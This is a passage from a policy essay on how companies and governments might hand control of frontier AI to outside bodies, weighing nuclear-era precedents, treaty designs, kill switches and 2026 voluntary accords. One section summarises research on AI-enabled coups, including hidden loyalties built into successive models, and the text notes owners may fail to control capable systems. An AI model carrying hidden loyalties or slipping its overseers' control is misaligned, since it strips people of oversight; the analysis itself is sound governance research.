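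Sources also disagree about how far the government should go. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, while *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) treats calls for government control as a reaction that every major technology provokes. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a milder idea from OpenAI's Sam Altman, in which leading AI companies would give 5 percent of their equity to American public funds. This would give the government income but very little control over the companies.

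When a government yields control to an international body, its own independence is at stake, as France's was in 1954. With AI, the United States would probably give up the most. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails and made winning the race against China a priority, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Nationalising the AI companies could make it harder to transfer control, because the government would then own the systems that others wanted it to share.

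A country without frontier AI has no such system to hand over. It would instead give up the chance to build one and depend on those who have it. Most countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were in a similar position, but they did not need other countries' nuclear weapons to run services such as hospitals, as they might need AI. MacAskill and rosehadshar want countries without frontier AI to receive large benefits and credible reassurance that nobody will violate their sovereignty. They warn that these countries might otherwise steal the technology, cut corners on safety or attack. They do not explain what would make the reassurance credible, and a lack of credibility was the weakness of Ukraine's memorandum.

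The table applies the ten conditions to each transfer. Its entries are rough judgements about AI as it stood in late 2026.

| Condition | Company to its government | Government to an international body | Country without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare everyday use | No | No, except perhaps for systems nobody has built yet | No, and dependence grows with use |
| Control already incomplete | Yes, since the state can take over | Partly | Yes |
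| Reward only acceptance brings | Limits on its rivals | Limits on rival countries | Access and a share of the benefits |
| Veto or share in command | Unlikely | Possible, but may not be enforceable | Unlikely |
| Believable guarantor | Courts, to some extent | None | Perhaps the supplier, which it also has reason to fear |
| Small steps | Feasible | Hard if capability jumps | Feasible, but hard to reverse later |
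| High cost | Yes, but the systems earn money | Low while companies pay | Yes, a strong reason to accept |
| Equal treatment | Yes, if the law binds every company | Difficult while one country leads | No |
| Ease of verification | Good with inspectors on site | Good for computing sites, poor for copies | Poor for the supplier's promises |
| Settled timetable | Depends on legislation | None | None |

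### Daily use and last resort

AI is already in everyday use, which makes it more like Bosnia's police than its army. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

There is much less evidence that AI could be decisive in a war, as atomic bombs were. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI had assisted a cyberattack that forced a government ministry's services offline, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The same week, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although experts noted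 that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. These are serious capabilities, but disabling a nuclear-armed country's deterrent would take far more, and the claim that an AI system could do it remains conjecture.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggest treating the two uses separately. They think a treaty on AI in general would fail because inspectors would struggle to tell military uses from civilian ones and would see too many secrets. They are more hopeful about a treaty against building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. No economy relies on superintelligence yet, so *d*, the loss of everyday use in the earlier model, would be close to zero.

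Developments since 2024 have weakened this distinction. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, wrote in November 2026 that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. If superintelligence develops from systems that companies use every day, preventing it could mean restricting how they use those systems.

The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems, so owners may not fully control what they build. Ukraine also lacked full control of its missiles, which made them easier to give up, but Moscow controlled them. If nobody can reliably control an AI system, handing it to an international body does not help, and the only useful concession is not to build it.

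### What outsiders can check

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Ukraine could not keep copies of the warheads it sent to Russia, but a government that handed over model weights could secretly keep a copy, and no inspector could be sure that it had not.

Model weights are also easier to steal than warheads. Katzke and Futerman think that if spies can steal the work of a country racing for superintelligence, rivals will keep pace with it, and if they can't, rivals may attack before it finishes. Hatz describes a related argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects key ideas to leak even under security as strict as the Manhattan Project's, which Soviet spies penetrated.

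Large computing sites are much easier to see. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to spot the huge data centres that superintelligence would need, without revealing anything rivals could not already observe. They add that whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into the chips could catch some of what satellites miss. They concede that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Hatz, citing Sastry and colleagues, adds that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that hardware controls may no longer contain a model once somebody releases its weights.

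Inspectors cannot tell what the computers inside a building are doing by looking at the building. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will cause harm, and methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to settle a dispute. A promise not to train very large models is therefore much easier to verify than a promise to delete one or to use it only for agreed purposes.

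### When capability moves faster than a treaty

Burnham hopes for an international agreement on AI at a summit in November 2027, but admits the world cannot wait that long to act. Ukraine took more than four years to send its warheads away, and the weapons did not become more powerful in the meantime. An AI treaty that took as long might restrict systems no longer in use.

The gap between rivals could also widen during the talks. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra writes that the top American companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, she argues, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. No one knows how strong this feedback will be.

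Powell's work on war shows why the pace of diplomacy matters as well as the pace of research. As an invented example, suppose a leading country's chance of winning a war rises by 0.05 every three months, and governments can revise a treaty once a year. The shift between revisions is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.25 for patient parties if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. If progress doubles in speed, the shift is 0.4, and the leader can no longer credibly promise its rival enough to keep the peace. Revising the treaty every six months would bring the shift back to 0.2.

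A nuclear war would probably destroy more than half of the prize, which puts the threshold above 1, and no shift in the odds can be that large. By this reasoning, even a decisive AI system would not provoke a war that both sides expected to be all-out. Katzke and Futerman worry that a rival might expect a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres to stay limited. If it expected the conflict to destroy only a tenth of the prize, the threshold would fall to about 0.11. The risk of war therefore depends a good deal on whether leaders believe they can contain it.

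### An authority that does not need people

Members of any shared force have to worry that its commander will turn it against them. When the force was an army, they had some protection that did not depend on the treaty, because people had to carry out the orders. Officers could change sides, as many in the U.S. Army did in 1861, and whole battalions could leave.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders limits what he can do. If AI systems and robots could fully replace these people, a ruler would need only the obedience of the systems. Forethought describes three ways this could lead to a coup:

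- **Open loyalty.** A head of state insists that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. In a crisis, the army deploys it before anyone has settled what it should do when his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has AI systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which passes it on until the army buys a model that contains it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack into military equipment or design weapons.

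The plotters would not need to control the entire army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

A share in command protects a group less if nobody inside the force can refuse orders on its behalf. Burundi's quotas protected each ethnic group because its own members made up half the army. A country with a seat on the board of an international AI project might have nobody inside the project whose refusal mattered. If the director ignored the board, the member countries would no longer have their own AI systems and could do little about it, so *p′* in the model would be close to zero.

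Forethought therefore advises against putting all frontier AI development into one project unless other dangers make it necessary. It wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and it wants independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties. It also wants AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, which would restore some of the restraint that soldiers provided. But somebody would have to decide in advance what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law.

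MacAskill and rosehadshar prefer to involve several governments. If each leader had a 20 percent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, and four would have to agree, the risk would fall to 0.16 percent. This assumes that the four do not influence one another, although democracies can drift towards authoritarian rule together. It also assumes that each government could stop the others, which the coup argument puts in doubt.

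Keeping several companies equally strong is another possible safeguard, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves less time for safety work. She would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company.

Much of this is conjecture. All three routes depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it heavily. AI has improved a great deal since then, but no country has replaced its soldiers with it. Governments have begun to discuss human control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records Burnham's call for humans always to keep control of AI. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,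 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither principle addresses the danger of a coup, since one person seizing power with an army of machines would satisfy both.

### Does a race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman address people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, they argue, a country building it faces three dangers in turn. A rival may attack to stop the project. If the project survives, its builders may lose control of a system stronger than any army, having had little time to make it safe. If they keep control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy.

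They conclude that each side would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. In their example, both sides get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. Their argument implies that if only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A side that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *r* can then expect 10*r* from holding back and 2*r* + (1 − *r*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *r* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why they think even rather poor verification could be enough.

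The result depends heavily on what a lone winner gets. If it could expect 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be at least 50 percent sure that the other would hold back. If it could expect 12, no amount of trust would be enough, because racing would be the better choice even against a rival that was certain to hold back. People who expect the leader to refuse any limit are in effect assuming that winning alone has a high value. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over the rest.

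They also show how a government could race to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not, an outcome they consider equally bad. They will go ahead, even though losing control could mean human extinction. To change their minds, a treaty would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10 percent, or new evidence would have to raise their estimate of the chance of losing control above 20 percent.

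The history of the atomic bomb partly supports the pessimists, since the United States would not give up its bombs before controls were working. But American leaders in 1946 did not fear losing control of their own bombs. If governments came to share the worries of Britain's AI Security Institute, winning alone would look much less attractive. The American government does not seem to share them yet. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States had tightened its limits on advanced chips days before Trump met Xi, and that China threatened countermeasures.

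Katzke and Futerman object to a race for superintelligence, not to a general technological lead, so a government could accept their argument and still restrict chip exports. A rival might find it hard to tell whether that government was pursuing superintelligence or only a general lead.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Much of this reasoning borrows from the history of nuclear weapons, and many researchers doubt that the comparison is useful. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the main objections:

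- AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while a bomb is a specific weapon.
- AI is software and is hard to detect.
- Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on.
- It changes quickly and unpredictably, which leaves treaties and institutions behind.
- There is no shared sense of danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

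The first objection is the most damaging to plans modelled on 1946. An authority that owned every powerful AI system might end up running much of the economy, whereas owning every dangerous uranium plant would have left most of it alone. The second objection is right about finished models but overstated for training. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by early 2027. Fujimoto and Benz repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's claim that AI advances in small laboratories and computing clusters, which may be true of some research. The role of companies matters mostly for the transfer from a company to its government, which can end the company's independence by law or by force.

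Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Ideas such as deterrence help researchers describe a rivalry precisely, and researchers can also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her argument is reasonable, but her review covers only works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI, so it probably leaves out many people who find the comparison useless. She also warns that AI may change faster than researchers can work out which period of nuclear history it resembles.

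The objection about a shared sense of danger has weakened since most of these works appeared. By the end of November 2026, the heads of leading AI companies and the British prime minister were calling for limits. But in 1946 the two governments that mattered most could see what the bomb had done to two cities, and still failed to agree. The evidence of danger from AI is less direct. Trump also wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

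## Proposals for shared control of AI, and what has been accepted

Most proposals for an international AI project take the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests Intelsat, a less famous organisation that ran communications satellites.

### Intelsat

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and manage a worldwide satellite system. The United States could have built one alone. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, had ordered the first satellite before there was a founding agreement. But American officials were competing with the Soviet Union for goodwill in developing countries, and thought a shared system would win more of it. They also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the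 telephone company AT&T, whose planned system would have served mainly rich countries.

Members' votes depended on how much they were expected to use the system. This gave the United States 60.1 percent at first, and a cap on newcomers' votes ensured that it would never have less than 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, however, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States needed some European votes. If the members could not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent for certain decisions, including budgets and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

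The 1964 agreement was temporary and committed the members to negotiating a permanent one. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position for a few years for the chance to bargain from a stronger one later. Talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979 and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business and the end of the Cold War had reduced American interest in it.

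The United States kept its promise to renegotiate and accepted terms that ended its majority, and this is encouraging for anyone planning a similar body for AI. But Intelsat's members gave up very little protective capability. Armed forces had their own classified satellites, the American government kept its rockets, and each member could own the ground stations on its soil. The Europeans had no satellite system to give up. Intelsat was therefore closer to the coal and steel community than to the European Defence Community.

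Forethought accepts that the military uses of advanced AI would matter much more. It also notes that the United States might be less willing to promise a later renegotiation if its lead were growing. The second difference seems the most important, because if AI speeds up AI research, the United States might have to give up its majority when it was strongest, and its partners would have no way to make it do so.

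### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a plan based on the precedent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The author presents the plan as tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

The project would have nine founders. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) are important to advanced chip production. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its members would ban frontier training outside it. China could join later but would not be a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse this. Countries that stayed out but did not train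 frontier models would receive a share of the profits, access to some AI systems and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from trade in AI.

| Shareholder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, companies and other investors | 23% |

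Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies and individuals could not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), so any four founders could block them.

The United States would also have a veto over major decisions, because everyone else would have at most 48 percent of the votes. To pass a major decision, it would need almost 15 percentage points from others. The nine founders together would have 67 percent, just enough. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares and one dissented, the remaining founders would have about 65 percent and would need votes from other countries.

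The allies get most of their protection from the requirement that the founders consent, but the draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits this requirement and asks for only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could then carry a major decision against all eight of its founding partners with the support of later members and countries in good standing, whose votes could bring its side's share up to 85 percent.

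Selling shares to companies could weaken the allies further. If companies bought the entire 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the American share of the vote would rise from 52 to 67.5 percent, enough for the United States to pass the two-thirds test alone. The same could happen at the start, before those shares were sold. The allies would therefore want a treaty that kept the founders' test and specified how to count the votes.

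### What stops the host from taking the machines

Voting rules protect the allies only as long as the United States obeys them, and half of the project's computing power would be on American soil. Forethought suggests three safeguards. The other half would be in other founding countries, much as the 1946 plan would have spread its atomic plants across countries. Every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the consent of six.

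Any four founders could therefore stop the United States from decrypting a stored model. But this rule ignores the size of each country's shareholding, so six of the eight smaller founders could also decrypt the model without the United States, which Washington would probably not accept. Dividing the weights also does less to protect a running model, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. A government that seized a working data centre would have a much better chance of extracting them.

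The kill switches are meant for such a seizure, but they need hardware that the host cannot tamper with. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically. It says that some of its mechanisms are not ready to use, particularly those that require changes to hardware. American engineers would also have physical access to the machines and perhaps years to find a way around the switch. Ukraine's president wanted a button to block missiles on his own territory, and his specialists could not make one work, whereas the smaller founders would be trying to block machines on the host's territory.

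Even a perfect switch would not help if an American agency secretly copied a model and ran it on other chips, because the agency's partners might not find out until it was too late. If the switch only cut the power, the host could eventually restore it, but if it destroyed the chips, a spy who stole one founder's codes could wreck the whole project.

The earlier model shows why the founders would disagree about the switch. In an invented example, a smaller founder has a 0.2 chance of prevailing on its own but 0.05 if it joins and the United States then turns on it. With *x* at 0.2, *b* at 0.05, *c* at 0.1 and *d* at zero, it needs to be 40 percent sure that the United States will keep its word. A switch that might fail could raise *p′* to 0.10, which lowers the requirement to 25 percent. With a reliable switch and a *p′* of 0.15, the smaller founder would not need to trust the United States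 at all.

The switch has the opposite effect for the United States. Suppose the country has a 0.8 chance alone, its partners promise it a share of 0.8, and *b* and *d* cancel out. If joining without a switch lowers its chance, *p′*, only to 0.75, it needs to be 33 percent sure of its partners. If the partners could turn off its most important machines and *p′* fell to 0.6, it would need to be 67 percent sure. The allies would therefore gain security largely at the expense of the United States, whose consent they need most.

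Forethought suggests that the United States might still agree in order to share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also press it to agree by threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to sell them to China. Forethought admits that such threats are far from likely today. They would become more plausible if governments believed that AI was about to improve itself very rapidly, but Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet.

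### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building the most powerful AI systems until researchers know how to make them safe. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would centre on the United States and China, the first members of its governing council.

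Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times the 10²⁴ maximum. But people could keep using existing models, so they would lose much less everyday use of AI than under a general ban. Forethought's draft treaty would let countries train models with up to 10²⁷ operations outside its project, a thousand times as many as Scher and colleagues would allow.

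The treaty's verification would have several parts:

1. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections.
2. Owners would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings.
3. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.
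4. Governments would track new chips from the factory.
5. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence would help them detect banned research.

Restricting research is the most controversial part of the plan. Scher and colleagues say that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. If this continued for four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would need only about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the level at which monitoring begins, so limits on chips alone would eventually stop working. But research is harder to inspect than chips, because researchers can develop ideas at home.

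The plan resembles the American proposal of 1946, with chips in place of uranium, and shares some of its difficulty with the order of steps. Each country would have to reveal where its chips were before it knew whether the other would comply. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures and moving to the full treaty in stages. They also concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to agree.

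Because the two countries are in unequal positions, they could also agree to a treaty that mainly restricts the leader. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company has automated nearly all remote work and the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the two governments agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. The United States gets peace in return, and China may also get older models or a share of the economic gains. The historical cases offer little support for such a deal, because unequal limits were acceptable mostly to countries with little to give up, such as West Germany in 1954, and the United States would have the most to give up.

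Delay could make the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train next. This would require more intrusive inspections and increase *d*. Companies already use AI to build their next models, so the treaty may need stricter terms than those proposed in 2025.

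### Leaving the treaty

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty between China and the members of NATO to limit AI. He recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it.

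Finke would also let a country withdraw from the treaty in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He is thinking mainly of a country outside the treaty that suddenly gets enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the signatories would have time to respond. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

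Earlier arms treaties show why he is cautious about it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, let each side leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The country that wants to leave largely decides whether events are extraordinary enough. The United States left in 2002, saying that the treaty prevented it from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

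In the model, an easy exit makes a country more willing to sign because it keeps *p′* close to *p*, but it also gives the other parties less warning. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues involves the same trade-off. It would keep chips and factories running so that people could go on using AI, and they admit that a country might then be able to break out quickly. Destroying the chips and factories could lengthen the time needed to break out to a decade or more, but few governments would agree to it.

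Another weakness of a fixed end date, as Finke points out, is that companies that expect the treaty to lapse will prepare for a burst of development. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries resumed training on the same day, China would still be behind, so it would be tempted to start early and in secret. American officials could foresee this and do the same.

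### Shares in AI companies

Open global investment would leave AI development to companies and let people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. A company could give some shares more votes than others and limit how much any one country could own. The host government would keep the power to regulate the company but would promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also spread its data centres among several countries, so that a government that broke its promise would not get all of them.

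This design is attractive because it relies on existing property law and stock markets and requires nobody to hand over an army or a weapon. A rival government that owned shares would profit if the company succeeded, so it might feel less need to race against it. Poor countries would have little influence, though, because they could not afford many shares.

This treats AI as an ordinary asset whose benefits owners can divide as money, and does much less to protect a country from another government that might use an AI system to dictate to it. In a crisis, the host country's laws would matter more than foreign shareholders' votes. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites the Defense Production Act, an American law that can oblige companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control how essential supplies are distributed. She thinks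 a literal reading might let the government monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training, although lawyers dispute how far the law could go. A foreign government might keep its dividends but lose any say over the technology.

### How the designs compare

The table judges the three designs by the ten conditions, with Intelsat for comparison. Its entries are again rough.

| Condition | Intelsat | Intelsat for AGI | Treaty | Open investment |
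|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare everyday use | No, but nobody lost a service | No, although older AI stays in use | Yes for superintelligence, no for AI research | No, but owners keep it |
| Control already incomplete | Yes for Europe | Yes for the allies, less so for the United States | Perhaps, if nobody can control superintelligence | Yes, since companies answer to governments |
| Reward only acceptance brings | Satellite service and technology | Chips, profits and votes | Protection from a rival's superintelligence | Profits |
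| Veto or share in command | American veto, with some allied influence | American veto, and a veto for any four founders | Seats for both leading countries | Shareholder votes, subject to the host's laws |
| Believable guarantor | None, and little need for one | None against the United States | None against either leading country | The host's courts, to some extent |
| Small steps | Temporary agreement first | Shares sold in stages | Possible, but finding chips reveals secrets early | Easy |
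| High cost | Yes, and members shared it | Yes, and members would share it | A reason to stop racing | Yes, and investors would share it |
| Equal treatment | No | No | Same rules, but the leader gives up more | Same rules for investors, not for the host |
| Ease of verification | Easy | Good for sites, poor for copies | Good for large sites, poor for research | Good for accounts, poor for the host's intentions |
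| Settled timetable | New terms in 1973 | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 | Five years in Finke's version | None |

Open investment would be the easiest to accept because it transfers the least control. The treaty best meets the condition on everyday use, which has the strongest support in the historical cases, but only if governments can separate superintelligence from the AI their economies rely on. Forethought's project offers its members more immediate rewards. The treaty and the project both depend on the United States, which is ahead in AI, controls most of what it would give up, and can refuse without facing the kind of sanctions that put pressure on the Bosnian Serbs.

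### What companies and governments have accepted

No government has adopted any of these designs. The measures companies and governments have accepted so far are much lighter, and most are voluntary.

| Measure | What changed | Degree of control | Can the owner withdraw alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The governments agreed to talk about AI and report incidents | None | Yes |
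| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promised internal checks and outside audits | Voluntary inspection | Yes |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside them | Voluntary inspection | Yes |
| EU powers, August 2026 | The European Commission began enforcing rules on general-purpose models | Inspection, with a veto over sales in the EU | Only by leaving the EU market |

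The EU has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, test the model, and restrict its sale or remove it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot stop an American company from training and using a model in the United States. Companies accept the rules because their competitors must follow them too and because access to the European market depends on compliance. The EU failed to use this kind of conditionality effectively in Bosnia, but here the reward is immediate.

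The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker. Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, have an internal team check this monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint any auditor and that the companies have not agreed on a common testing method.

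By the definition used here, this is not yet external control, because the company can overrule everyone involved. An auditor can report a problem to the board committee but cannot stop a release, and the company can decline to renew the auditor's contract. The accord leaves open the possibility that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

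The accord meets several of the conditions that favour acceptance. It requires little of the companies, treats the six signatories alike and leaves them in charge of their models. It may also help them avoid stricter rules. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), says that in June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The firm saw the September accord as a move towards lighter regulation.

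The companies have since set a deadline of the end of 2026 for setting up the internal teams and hiring auditors, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December. They also want independent oversight to begin with a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review whether they are keeping to the accord. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but nobody can penalise a company that hasn't.

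The government's own new bodies are mainly concerned with American leadership in AI, and neither, as announced, would give outsiders control over what companies build. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it will coordinate prosecutions for the misuse of AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

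The embedded evaluators could provide better inspection than the accord does, because people who work inside a company may see problems before a finished model reaches an auditor. But Anthropic and OpenAI made these pledges themselves and can end them. An evaluator who depends on a company for access may also hesitate to embarrass it. The arrangement would be stronger if a government chose the evaluators, or if a company had to explain publicly why it removed one.

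The dialogue between the United States and China transfers no control, so it is easy to accept but achieves little by itself. It could become an early stage of the treaty that Scher and colleagues want, since governments need some way to report an accident before they can discuss inspecting each other's data centres.

### A withdrawn pledge and a refused condition

Companies have also tried to limit themselves. Anthropic had promised to pause developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy under which it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. No outside body could enforce the old promise, so Anthropic was free to reverse it. The change suggests that equal treatment matters more for AI companies than it did in most of the historical cases, because a company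 that stops alone falls behind its rivals.

In another dispute early that year, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop them, the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

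Anthropic was in effect asking the Pentagon to accept a private company's veto over part of its military power. The Pentagon used the models regularly, had other suppliers, and gained nothing from the two restrictions that it could not get elsewhere. Its refusal is unsurprising under the ranked conditions. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would be harder for the Pentagon to avoid, because changing companies would not remove them.
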